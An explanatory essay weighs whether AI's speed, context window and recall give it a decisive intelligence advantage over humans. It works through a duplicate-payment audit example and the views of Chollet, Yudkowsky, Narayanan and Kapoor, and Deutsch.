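# Do speed and extra working memory give an AI a decisive intelligence advantage over humans?

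## What is being compared, and with whom

Language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write faster than any person, can take hundreds of pages into account at once and retain an enormous number of facts from their training. People think more slowly, hold only a few things in mind at a time and forget most of what they read. Some researchers and philosophers expect speed and memory alone to give AI a decisive intelligence advantage over humans. Others reply that people made up for their slow thinking and limited memory long ago with writing, computers and organisations, as the AI researcher François Chollet argued in a March 2026 statement.

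Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. For example, someone might have to find an error in a company's 2,000 pages of accounts. Page 212 records a $480,000 payment to a supplier, and page 1,640 records the same payment again under a slightly different spelling of the supplier's name.

A person with only the pages would need about 67 hours to read them, at two minutes a page, and would catch the error only if the figure on page 1,640 reminded them of one they had read a week earlier. With a spreadsheet, the same person may need only minutes, because sorting all payments by amount puts the two entries side by side. (This assumes that the figures are already in the spreadsheet and that the person thinks of sorting them that way.) A firm of auditors could divide the pages among twenty people and finish in an afternoon, but pages 212 and 1,640 would probably go to different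 people, so the firm would need a procedure for comparing entries between them. An AI could read all the pages in one go, or nearly, and compare any entry with any other. Its advantage is very large over the person without tools and very small over the person with the spreadsheet.

### Speed

"Faster" can mean that a system completes each step sooner or that it does more steps at once. Checking 5,000 invoices for a missing signature can be divided up, so a thousand checkers will finish nearly a thousand times sooner than one. Tracing a suspicious payment through a chain of six subsidiaries has to be done in order, because nobody can look up the fourth company before learning from the third which one it is. Extra checkers don't speed up that search, so the only way to finish sooner is to make each step quicker.

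A language model's speed is usually measured in tokens per second. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Models write their tokens in sequence, so the rate is a fair guide to the first sort of speed. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis lists 45 to 49 tokens a second for an OpenAI model in its profile *GPT-6 Astra*, and 62 for an Anthropic model in *Claude Fable 5.1*. At three quarters of a word per token, those rates are about 2,000 to 2,800 words a minute. Models read even faster than they write, and today's can take in several books in seconds, according to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026).

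An answer can take much longer than you would expect from these rates, because current models first write out long reasoning that the user does not see. GPT-6 Astra took between 3 and 19 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, depending on how much effort the tester asked for.

It is much easier to buy more copies of a model than a much faster one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page for its strongest public model, advertises a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times quicker for twice the price. It also describes the model coordinating hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand, each working on its own piece of a job. Genewein and colleagues note that running more copies does not make any single copy more intelligent, though a large organisation of copies might be far more capable than one. Such an organisation might also run into the auditors' problem. In Anthropic's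 *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for software developers, each subagent explores its part at length and then returns a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. A summary that short could easily omit an ordinary-looking payment on page 212. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "speed superintelligence" to mean a faster mind rather than a larger group of minds. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a system that does what a typical human mind can do but much faster.

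### Working memory

Working memory is the small amount of information a mind can hold and combine at one moment. The classic estimate comes from the psychologist George Miller, who reported in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) that people can repeat back about seven unrelated items after hearing them once. The number hardly depends on how much information each item carries. In one experiment he describes, people managed about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) and about five words drawn at random from a list of 1,000. A binary digit carries one bit of information and each word carries about ten, so the five words held roughly fifty bits, compared with nine for the digits. Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks, where a chunk is several items learned as one unit, so that they take up one place in working memory.

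With practice, people can fit more into each chunk. Miller's best example is Sidney Smith, a psychologist who drilled himself in renaming groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 111 became 7. Smith could remember twelve of the new digits, so with three binary digits in each, he could repeat back 36 zeros and ones. With larger groups he could repeat about 40. Volunteers who practised for only five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than the experimenters had expected from their memory for the new digits, apparently because the renaming interferes with remembering until it is almost automatic. An experienced auditor has presumably learned to do something similar with accounts, and sees a duplicate payment where a trainee sees two dates, two amounts and two account codes.

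Miller had offered seven as a rough estimate, but Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the underlying limit averages about four chunks. This limit appears when experimenters stop people from silently rehearsing the items or grouping them into larger units. The average covers quite different cases. Studies cited in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* found that people could hold between four and five colours but only one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair.

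The closest equivalent to working memory in a language model is the context window, the amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's documentation, *Context windows*, calls it a "working memory". Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000. Whether the 2,000 pages of accounts fit depends on how many tokens each page holds. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so the accounts would take up about 800,000 tokens and fit in either window. Artificial Analysis estimates that a million tokens is about 1,500 A4 pages, which would make the accounts about 1.3 million tokens, too long for both. The model would then have to summarise, take notes and go back to the files, as a person does.

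Comparing a million tokens with four chunks doesn't settle the question, because a token is a fragment of text, while a chunk can be a whole idea that took years to learn. Text in the context window is also, in one respect, more like papers on a desk than thoughts in a head, since it is available but the model may or may not use it. Unlike a desk, however, the window has a mechanism for relating everything in it to everything else. In the transformer, the design these models are based on, every token can draw on every other, which makes *n*² pairs for *n* tokens. That is 640 billion pairs for 800,000 tokens, compared with 16 for four chunks counted the same way.

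The mechanism has its own limits. Developers at Anthropic describe an "attention budget" that each added token depletes, and report that models recall material less accurately as the window fills. They wrote this around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, several generations ago, and the problem has since shrunk. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on OpenAI's test of finding eight planted items in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% in texts of up to a million. But the model is told what to look for in such a test, so the scores don't show whether it would notice an important detail unprompted, as the auditor must on page 212.

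### Near-perfect recall

Working memory holds the information a mind is using now, and recall brings back information it encountered earlier, such as last year's accounts, an obscure tax rule or a similar fraud at another company. Near-perfect recall can bring back almost anything once seen or stored. People often call it eidetic or photographic memory when they attribute it to a person.

A language model draws on two different stores of information. One is its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, which hold a great deal of knowledge after training. Anthropic's *Parametric memory* explains that the model acquires this knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict text. The knowledge is far broader than any person's but only moderately reliable. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, which Artificial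 Analysis (2026) reported in September as the best result it had measured. Of the questions it did not get right, it still offered an answer to 72.6%, so its answers would need checking.

The other store consists of files and databases that the model can search. Recall from these can be exact, and an AI can copy them to other machines without loss. But a person at a keyboard can search the same files. Of the three advantages, recall shrinks most obviously when people can use their usual tools.

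### Four human baselines

The human side of the comparison can take at least four forms. One is a single unaided person. Another is a person with external tools that do part of the thinking or remembering, such as notes, diagrams, databases, calculators and software. A third is an organisation whose members have such tools and divide the work. A fourth is people who have all of this and AI as well, such as an auditor who uses a model to flag thirty suspicious pairs of entries and then telephones the suppliers.

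Statements about superhuman AI often leave unclear what is being compared, and with whom, though whether AI has a decisive advantage can depend on this. The comparison also changes over time, because better computers help people too. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this but expect AI to benefit disproportionately, because faster hardware speeds up an AI's own thinking but only a human's tools.

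They also see that a moving human threshold is a problem for any definition of superintelligence. If people may use whatever they can invent, they could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. To rule this out, their working definition limits people to the technology and culture of 2010, which included spreadsheets and search engines but no language models. A superintelligence must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology and culture. It should also need less time, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The human side is then about as large as a research field or a big corporation, and 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work.

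They also consider an alternative definition, in which people can use the AI. A system would count as superintelligent once it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They call this "human obsolescence" and think it is a higher standard, possibly much higher, because people working with AI may keep contributing long after the AI has overtaken people working without it. They also warn against reading too much into the name, since humans would still have to direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile. For the rest of their report they keep the 2010 definition.

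Each definition names a baseline, which is an improvement on "smarter than humans". But the 2010 group is idealised. Tens of thousands of experts rarely coordinate well for a decade, so an AI could fall short of that definition and still outdo every real organisation. Neither definition specifies where a system's superiority must come from. A system might qualify by thinking faster, by running a million ordinary copies, or by having kinds of ideas that nobody has had before.

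### Faster, decisive or different in kind

Suppose the AI finds the duplicate payment in ten minutes and the audit firm, which has procedures to follow and other clients to serve, takes three weeks. The AI is then faster at something people can also do, which is a modest claim and often easy to establish.

Now suppose the company is for sale and bids close on Friday. The bidder with the AI knows that profits were $480,000 higher than the books show, and can afford to offer more. The bidder with the auditors does not know this yet. The auditors are able to find and understand the error, but they do so only after bids close. The AI has therefore given its user a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to win contests that matter. Speed does not always have this effect. If the only proof of the duplicate is a paper receipt in the supplier's office, and the office is closed until Monday,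 neither bidder can confirm the error in time.

A difference in kind is a much stronger claim. It means that the weaker side could never close the gap, whatever time, tools or cooperation it had. In the accounts, this would require an error that no auditors could ever find, or could not follow even when someone explained it, however long they worked and whatever software they had. An AI that does a firm's three weeks of work in ten minutes is not evidence of such a difference, nor is one that wins every auction. Even human obsolescence would not be enough, because people may still be able to do a task when they can't improve on a machine's work. For example, a person with a pencil can do long division but adds nothing to a pocket calculator's ability to do it.

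The two stronger claims also need different baselines. The definition of a difference in kind includes time, tools and cooperation, so a comparison with one unaided person cannot establish it. The AI has to be compared with the best-equipped human organisation imaginable, but that organisation's tools cannot include the AI itself, or the gap would disappear by definition. The 2010 cut-off was meant to close the same loophole. A decisive advantage depends on the actual opponent, who in most contests in 2026 can also use a language model.

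## The view that people already get these advantages from tools

Chollet wrote the machine-learning library Keras and co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks. He agrees that machines will think faster than people, hold more in mind and forget less, but in a series of posts in March 2026 he argued that this will matter less than many people expect. He regards intelligence as a ratio with an upper limit, and thinks clever people are already fairly near that limit. In his view, speed, working memory and recall are separate from the ratio, and people can mostly get them from external tools.

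The argument requires both that people are near the limit of intelligence and that tools are a good substitute for a fast mind with a large memory. An AI could pull ahead by being more intelligent if the first claim is false, or through speed and memory alone if the second is false.

### Intelligence as a ratio

Chollet worked out the ratio in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met. For a single task, and leaving out the details, this comes to:

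intelligence = (skill gained × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two trainee auditors, Ana and Ben, start with the same knowledge and learn to recognise forged invoices. Both end up catching 95% of forgeries, but Ana needs 40 examples to reach that level and Ben needs 400. By Chollet's definition, Ana is more intelligent at this task because she turned experience into skill more efficiently. The comparison would be unfair if she had grown up in a print shop, because she would have had relevant practice before the training began. Chollet corrects for prior knowledge and practice because a system with unlimited amounts of either can become very good at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle a new one.

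A third trainee, Cara, needs 400 examples, like Ben, but studies them ten times as fast and finishes on the same afternoon as Ana. Her ratio is the same as Ben's because it is based on examples, not hours. Her employer may not consider them equal, since Cara can do the job by that evening, before Ben can.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, raises the possibility that the everyday notion of intelligence is broader than his, while accepting that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. The disagreement is partly about the word, since Cara's speed is worth the same to her employer whether or not it counts as intelligence.

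Memory is a more serious difficulty. Ben may have needed 400 examples because he had forgotten the first hundred by the time he reached the last. With a better memory he would have needed fewer, and his ratio would have risen. The 2019 paper includes memory in what the definition covers, whereas the 2026 posts list working memory and recall among the advantages machines have besides intelligence.

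### A ball that gets rounder

Chollet compares intelligence to the roundness of a ball. Smoothing a lumpy ball makes a visible difference, but a nearly spherical ball can't get much rounder. He says people often picture intelligence as something more like height, with no obvious upper limit, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000.

There must be some limit, because no learner can get more out of its experience than the experience contains. Suppose that any set of fewer than 25 invoices would leave several explanations of the forgeries equally plausible. Ana's 40 examples are 360 fewer than Ben's 400, but a perfect learner would save only another 15. Chollet thinks clever people are roughly in Ana's position, close to the limit but not quite at it as individuals. (The physicist David Deutsch also expects no large gap between minds, but for a different reason, that all general thinkers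 have the same range.) But the image of the ball doesn't show where the limit is. If two invoices were enough, a perfect learner would be twenty times as efficient as Ana.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to the posts, Towell takes the limit to be Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can carry it out, so nobody can measure how far people fall short of it by comparing the two directly.

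How near a learner is to the limit also depends on the problems it faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrates this in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with Laplace's rule for predicting coin flips, which puts the probability of heads at (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate will be close to 73% after a couple of hundred flips, and from then on even a genius could hardly do better. But if the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the rule stays at about 50% forever, while a child would soon be right nearly every time. The rule is therefore very near the limit for one kind of sequence and very far from it for another. Towell makes the same point about people, who may be near the limit on the sorts of problem their ancestors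 faced and far from it on others.

Until recently, tests of efficient learning seemed to favour Chollet's view. Towell could still cite people's scores of about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to measure efficient learning, while AI systems with far more data and computing power did significantly worse. In September 2026 the comparison favoured AI on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from Chollet's foundation. Its games are unfamiliar, turn-based and without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher if they need fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

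This is evidence that ordinary people are not at the limit, at least in games of this kind. It is weaker evidence about clever people, the only ones Chollet's claim covers. It is also unclear how much the model's training helped. ARC Prize restricts the games to very basic prior knowledge, but the model had still read more than any tester could in a lifetime, and the ratio is supposed to correct for that. The foundation points out that its games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence.

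### The 2017 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet's view of tools is much older than the posts. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, an essay his website dates to 27 November 2017, he argued against the idea that an AI slightly more capable than people would design a better AI, which would do the same in turn, until people were far behind. He replied that a brain achieves little by itself. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, he wrote, would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. He added that even today, people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over their circumstances. He concluded that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the internet, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves".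 On this view, improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in December 2017. He thought the record of very clever people proved little, because they all had much the same kind of brain. Einstein's was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so his life isn't evidence of what such a brain would do. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human. It did this without the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over many generations in books and the teaching of masters.

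He also questioned why external tools should favour people. An AI can use the same books and software, and can have what he called a "high-bandwidth" connection to them, without having to read a screen and type. This seems right, so Chollet has to compare a person with tools to an AI with tools. It isn't enough to show that tools make people far more capable, which everyone accepts.

The two disagreed most sharply about speed. Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers ran at the same speed. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. The researchers would still have to wait for experiments, but they could choose smaller ones.

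That guess of a 50-fold gain assumes that the researchers could cut all their waiting to about 2% of the time the whole job takes now. If a share *s* of today's working time does not speed up at all and the rest becomes 1,000 times faster, the overall gain is 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/1000), which equals 50 when *s* is about 2%. That looks optimistic for work that depends on large experiments. But at 20% the gain would still be about five, which is a big lead for one laboratory over another. *s* would have to be close to 100% for brains not to be a significant bottleneck, and Chollet gave no good reason to think it is. His later posts, which concede that machines will benefit from faster processing, are easier to defend.

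Yudkowsky also doubted that large numbers of people can make up for each person's limits. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky blamed the low bandwidth of human speech, which makes it a very inefficient way to connect brains. This was only one game, and Kasparov won it with an ordinary human brain, so it is better evidence that crowds don't overcome individual limits than that notebooks or software don't.

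Yudkowsky's most general objection applies directly to Chollet's ball analogy, although Chollet had not yet published the analogy when Yudkowsky wrote. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to infer that something is harmless because it has a limit. A supernova isn't infinitely hot, but no protective suit would help anyone standing next to one. An upper limit on intelligence is reassuring only if people are close to it, and they may be close in one respect but not in others.

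### The price of using a tool

People can get an advantage from a tool and still have to spend time each time they use it. In the example of the company's accounts, a spreadsheet removed nearly all of the AI's lead because a single instruction, to sort the payments by amount, completed almost all of the job. Many jobs need a series of instructions instead. If the auditor is following a trail of suspicious payments, they have to look at each result before deciding what to search for next. If there are *n* rounds, and each takes the tool *t* minutes and the person *h* minutes, the whole search takes *n* × (*t* + *h*) minutes.

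With 200 rounds and three minutes of reading and thinking in each, the auditor needs ten hours even if the database answers instantly. A better database wouldn't help, because *t* is already zero. An AI that spends five seconds on each round finishes in about 17 minutes. The auditor could catch up by writing a program to follow the trail, but only if they could say in advance how to choose the next search. Ordinary software gives people a machine's speed when they can specify the job beforehand, and much less of it when the job needs their judgement along the way. (If a bank took a week to answer each enquiry, of course, the search would take nearly four years for either of them.)

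Using tools for recall has a similar drawback. A person who has stored every page of the accounts can retrieve any of them exactly, but has to know that a page is worth retrieving and then spend time reading it. The drawback may be greater for working memory, since Towell objects that notes store information without combining it.

AI models provide unusually direct evidence of how much is lost by relying on notes, because an experimenter can take away a model's memory of its own thinking and leave it with notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such a comparison, made in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra. In the foundation's original set-up, the model could see a record of its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and reasoning that had led to them. It had to work out the game afresh at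 every move, and scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning, and summarised the older material instead of discarding it, the model scored 38.3% and wrote only about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize found the same pattern with GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning. More reasoning effort did not make up the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the fuller memory even when the testers set its reasoning effort to none, 34 points higher than with notes and maximum effort. Even on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that the model solved both ways, it was about 3.66 times faster with the fuller memory and used 49% fewer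 tokens.

People who take notes are in a better position than these models were, because they also remember things they didn't write down. They have also used notes all their lives, whereas OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the experiments don't show how large the effect would be in people. But they are evidence against Chollet's separation of memory from intelligence. The scores measure how efficiently a player learns an unfamiliar game, which is very close to the ratio Chollet uses to define intelligence, and they rose steeply when the same model could remember more. An AI with a much better memory than a person's might therefore also be more intelligent by his definition.

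### Power instead of intelligence

An auditor who can't specify the search in advance might give it to a tool with some judgement of its own, which in 2026 means an AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think any fair comparison between humans and AI has to allow for people using such tools. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which treats AI as a tool comparable to electricity or the internet rather than as a new species.

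Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power rather than intelligence, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors but have vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and technology. In this view, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. If the brain never fixed the limits of human ability, then a machine with a better brain doesn't automatically leave people behind, since people can use the machine as another tool. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

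They make an exception for chess and similar tasks, where a human partner can hardly do better than accept the machine's move. But in most areas, they argue, speed is irrelevant because the work doesn't require fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated systems for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. They also expect that people perform close to the best possible level in some important fields, including political forecasting, because so much of the error there can't be eliminated.

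Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the example of AlphaGo Zero, arguing that an AI that learns very quickly in a simulation may learn much more slowly where its mistakes can hurt people. AlphaZero, a related program, could learn by playing itself for a few hours because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people.

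The distinction between intelligence and power is useful, but it doesn't establish as much as its proponents want. Technology explains why a modern engineer has more power than a Stone Age hunter with the same brain, but not why chimpanzees never developed engineering. Yudkowsky had already made this point to Chollet, saying that anyone who argues that better brains make little difference has to explain why human brains made so much. The dispute is over whether AI's advantage over people will be like the engineer's over the hunter or like the human's over the chimpanzee.

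Their remark about speed is also too narrow. Most auditors and lawyers have no use for an AI that reacts in a millisecond, but they could use one that does three weeks of their work in a morning, which doesn't require fast reactions. In the example of the company for sale, the bidder with the AI won because the auditors didn't finish by Friday.

A team of a person and an AI can always match the AI by copying its answer, so it is nearly true by definition that the AI is no better than the team. The issue is whether the person contributes anything or slows the AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that having a human approve every decision would remove much of the benefit of automation, and that people who do so tend to approve decisions without properly checking them or lose to less careful competitors. In the search for payments, a supervisor who spent three minutes on each of the AI's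 200 steps would turn 17 minutes back into ten hours. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looser forms of control, such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. That could keep people in charge, but it wouldn't let them follow the work as fast as the AI does it.

Some critics think the view concedes too much. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan to expect that AI will make most decisions even for an executive like Apple's Tim Cook. The writer, who worries about having misunderstood the view, notes that people moved on to work with their brains when machines replaced muscle, and asks what they will do when machines replace brains. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects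 don't make AI similar to earlier technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later companion to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "normal" was never meant to downplay the adjustments people will face, and that ideally the title would have been "AI as Technology". Changing the title wouldn't settle what work would be left for human brains.

Chollet's claim about the limit would gain support if AI systems' learning efficiency, adjusted for prior knowledge, levelled off a little above that of the best people on many kinds of task. It would lose support if the systems came to need only a tenth as many examples as the best people. His claim about tools could be tested by having skilled people and an AI work on the same problems, with the same good conventional software and the same deadline. If the people regularly came close, the remaining gap would be marginal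 in practice. If they came close only when given ten times as long, tools would give them the AI's advantages, but too slowly for many contests.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, removing the person from the team will usually make results worse, or at least leave the organisation without control it needs. It would count against them if AI working alone did as well as AI with expert partners across most of medicine, law and research, because chess would then no longer be an exception. Such evidence would not cover military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor exclude from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. War is among the contests in which a lead of a few minutes could matter most.

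## The view that all general thinkers share one range

Chollet expects people to keep up because he thinks they are already close to the limit of intelligence. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, sees no limit to what people can come to understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that human beings can explain anything that can be explained at all. An AI might think faster than people or remember more, but it could never grasp an explanation that was closed to them. He went through the argument again in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and concluded that people and AGIs have the same range. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which Deutsch means an AI capable of every type of thinking that people are capable of.)

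The argument has one part about hardware, meaning brains and chips, and another about software, the programs that run on them. The hardware part rests on a well-established idea in computer science. The software part is closer to a conjecture and draws most of the serious objections.

### Universal computers

A simple pocket calculator can add but can't check spelling, however long it runs. A laptop can do both because it is a universal computer. With the right program and enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. The mathematician Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, following a short table of rules. It can imitate any other machine of its type if the tape starts with a description of that machine. Modern computers are much faster, but they can't compute anything that Turing's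 machine couldn't compute eventually.

Deutsch's everyday example of general-purpose computing is the chip in his washing machine. Fifty years ago a manufacturer would have built a circuit that could only run washing machines, but now it is cheaper to buy a general-purpose chip and program it. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that nobody would want to play video games on that chip. Deutsch agreed that screens, sensors and the like will always need special hardware, but said that the underlying computation can be general.

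Brains are universal too, since anyone who can follow written rules can do what Turing's machine does, with paper instead of tape. Brains also work partly through hormones and other chemicals, so it is less obvious that they can't do more than a universal computer. Deutsch replies that a computer can simulate these chemicals. He told Naval in *The Deutsch Files III* (2024) that he had proved the general principle about physics behind this reply, assuming quantum theory is true.

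If every brain and every AI can run the same programs, hardware can limit a mind only through speed and memory. Deutsch argues that people can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to make their own thinking just as fast.

But perhaps some kinds of thought need special hardware. Suppose mathematical insight depended on a part of the brain that some people are born without. That part would communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed which signals to send could do the same job for anyone who lacked it.

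### Rees's mysteries

The astrophysicist Martin Rees doubts that human understanding can grow forever. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014), he wrote that the human intellect "may hit the buffers", though not for a long time in most fields. He suggested that some truths may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Rees (2010) predicted that the beings who see the sun die will be as different from us as we are from an insect, and that string theory and brain science might be "a doddle" for them.

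The LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage from the book in which Deutsch answers Rees. He argues that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can help them, as pencil and paper long have. If they lack something that no computer could supply, then part of the world is permanently inexplicable to them, which Deutsch considers "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He finds a realm that only superhumans can explain no more credible than the Greek gods.

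Rees's prediction about string theory doesn't conflict with this view, since people already study string theory and "a doddle" only means something easy. His more general worry does conflict with it, and Deutsch answers that worry too quickly. No ape understands quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. So Deutsch has to show both that people have crossed a threshold that apes have not and that there is no further threshold beyond it.

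Deutsch bases this view on how people create knowledge. Biological evolution can reach a new design only through small changes, and every intermediate creature has to survive. But an aircraft engineer can propose a completely different tailplane in one sentence and find out what is wrong with it before anyone builds it. Deutsch told Naval that this is what he means by calling people universal: "We can get to any idea." In another of the interviews, Naval's *David Deutsch*, he said that no way of creating knowledge is more powerful than the human one.

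The comparison shows that people escaped one restriction on evolution, but they may still be subject to others. In the book, Deutsch himself calls it only a "guess" that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer like a person, and he told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it.

Deutsch also told Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. He argues that anyone who claims a limit has to explain why it exists, and that the explanations offered so far are bad. Mathematicians do have a good explanation of why some propositions are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle whether they are true. But even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, Deutsch says, physicists could call it *f*(*x*) and study its properties, so they could still understand the law even though they couldn't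 make some predictions.

This is a reasonable reply to Rees, who doesn't name a specific truth that people could never grasp. It is weaker as evidence that no such truth exists because, as a commenter in the LessWrong thread points out, people couldn't offer a counterexample they were unable to think of.

### A language model worked out by hand

Another commenter objects that real brains are finite, while a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, and that a limit on memory also limits the theories a person can entertain. Deutsch answers that his computer is finite too, and will eventually break down, but it behaves exactly like a universal machine on any task that fits within its limits. He distinguishes a shortage of time or memory from an inability to run the program. For example, no computer could simulate the whole universe, but only because it would run out of time and memory.

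Suppose a language model needs about 10<sup>11</sup> arithmetic operations to produce one token, roughly two for each of its 50 billion weights. A person with the weights on paper (100 million pages, at 500 numbers per page) could do the same arithmetic by hand. At one operation every ten seconds, a token would take 10<sup>12</sup> seconds, or about 32,000 years without a break. A million people dividing the work perfectly would need twelve days. At 50 tokens a second, the model is about fifty trillion times faster than the person working alone.

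To find the duplicate payment in the 2,000 pages of accounts, the model first has to process about 800,000 tokens. Doing that computation by hand would take 25 billion years, more than four times the six billion years Rees says the sun has left.

If the person made no mistakes, they would get the same result as the model. In this sense the two are equal, because the model can't compute anything that a person with enough paper and time could not. But this equality doesn't help anyone who wants the accounts checked. Deutsch accepts that some problems take too long to solve, and mentions route-planning problems that people couldn't solve in the age of the universe. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique of his view, compares it to treating all computers as equally capable because they are all universal. That is a fair objection to inferring equal performance from equal range, but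 it doesn't show that the ranges differ.

### Following the steps and understanding them

The person doing the sums would also see only billions of multiplications, with no idea that they concerned a supplier or $480,000. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Several commenters in the thread use examples like this to argue that Deutsch has confused computing with understanding. One says that understanding something means forming opinions about it and fitting it into a picture of the world, which a person can fail to do even after carrying out every step correctly.

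A defender of Deutsch in the thread replies that he never equated the two. This seems right, because his answer to Rees distinguishes a lack that "mere automation" could remedy from one that it could not. But the reply makes the hardware half of the argument much less important, because the chip in a washing machine is also a universal computer and understands nothing. Whatever allows people to understand quantum theory must therefore be in their software, and nobody has proved that human software can reach every explanation.

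Deutsch's view, however, requires only that people can follow an explanation once they have it, not that they can repeat a model's calculations. Following an explanation is usually far easier than finding it. Someone who would need billions of years to work out the model's answer by hand can read "pages 212 and 1,640 record the same payment" in a few seconds and check it in a few minutes. Deutsch would be wrong only if there were some explanation that people couldn't understand even after the AI had broken it into small steps, taught them the background and given them all the memory they needed.

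One commenter says he could have taught his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but not why anyone would want to, or what group theory implies for the physics of semiconductors. He accepts, though, that he could come to understand anything if he very slowly added hardware to his brain until it felt like part of his own mind. He only doubts that this later self could explain it to him as he is now. That doubt is compatible with Deutsch's view, since the kindergartner also had to grow up before he could understand these things.

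### Extending a brain

Deutsch told Patel that a gap in hardware is "easily fixable by adding more hardware". Early in the interview, Patel objected that nobody can expand the memory and speed of a human brain easily or without limit. He was right that it isn't easy. A company can rent more computers for its AI in minutes, but no surgeon can expand a person's working memory.

Deutsch pointed out to Naval that if an AGI copies itself on the same computer, each copy has half the memory and half the processor cycles, unless someone buys another computer. But an AGI can buy another computer and run on it, while people can use the computers they buy only as external tools.

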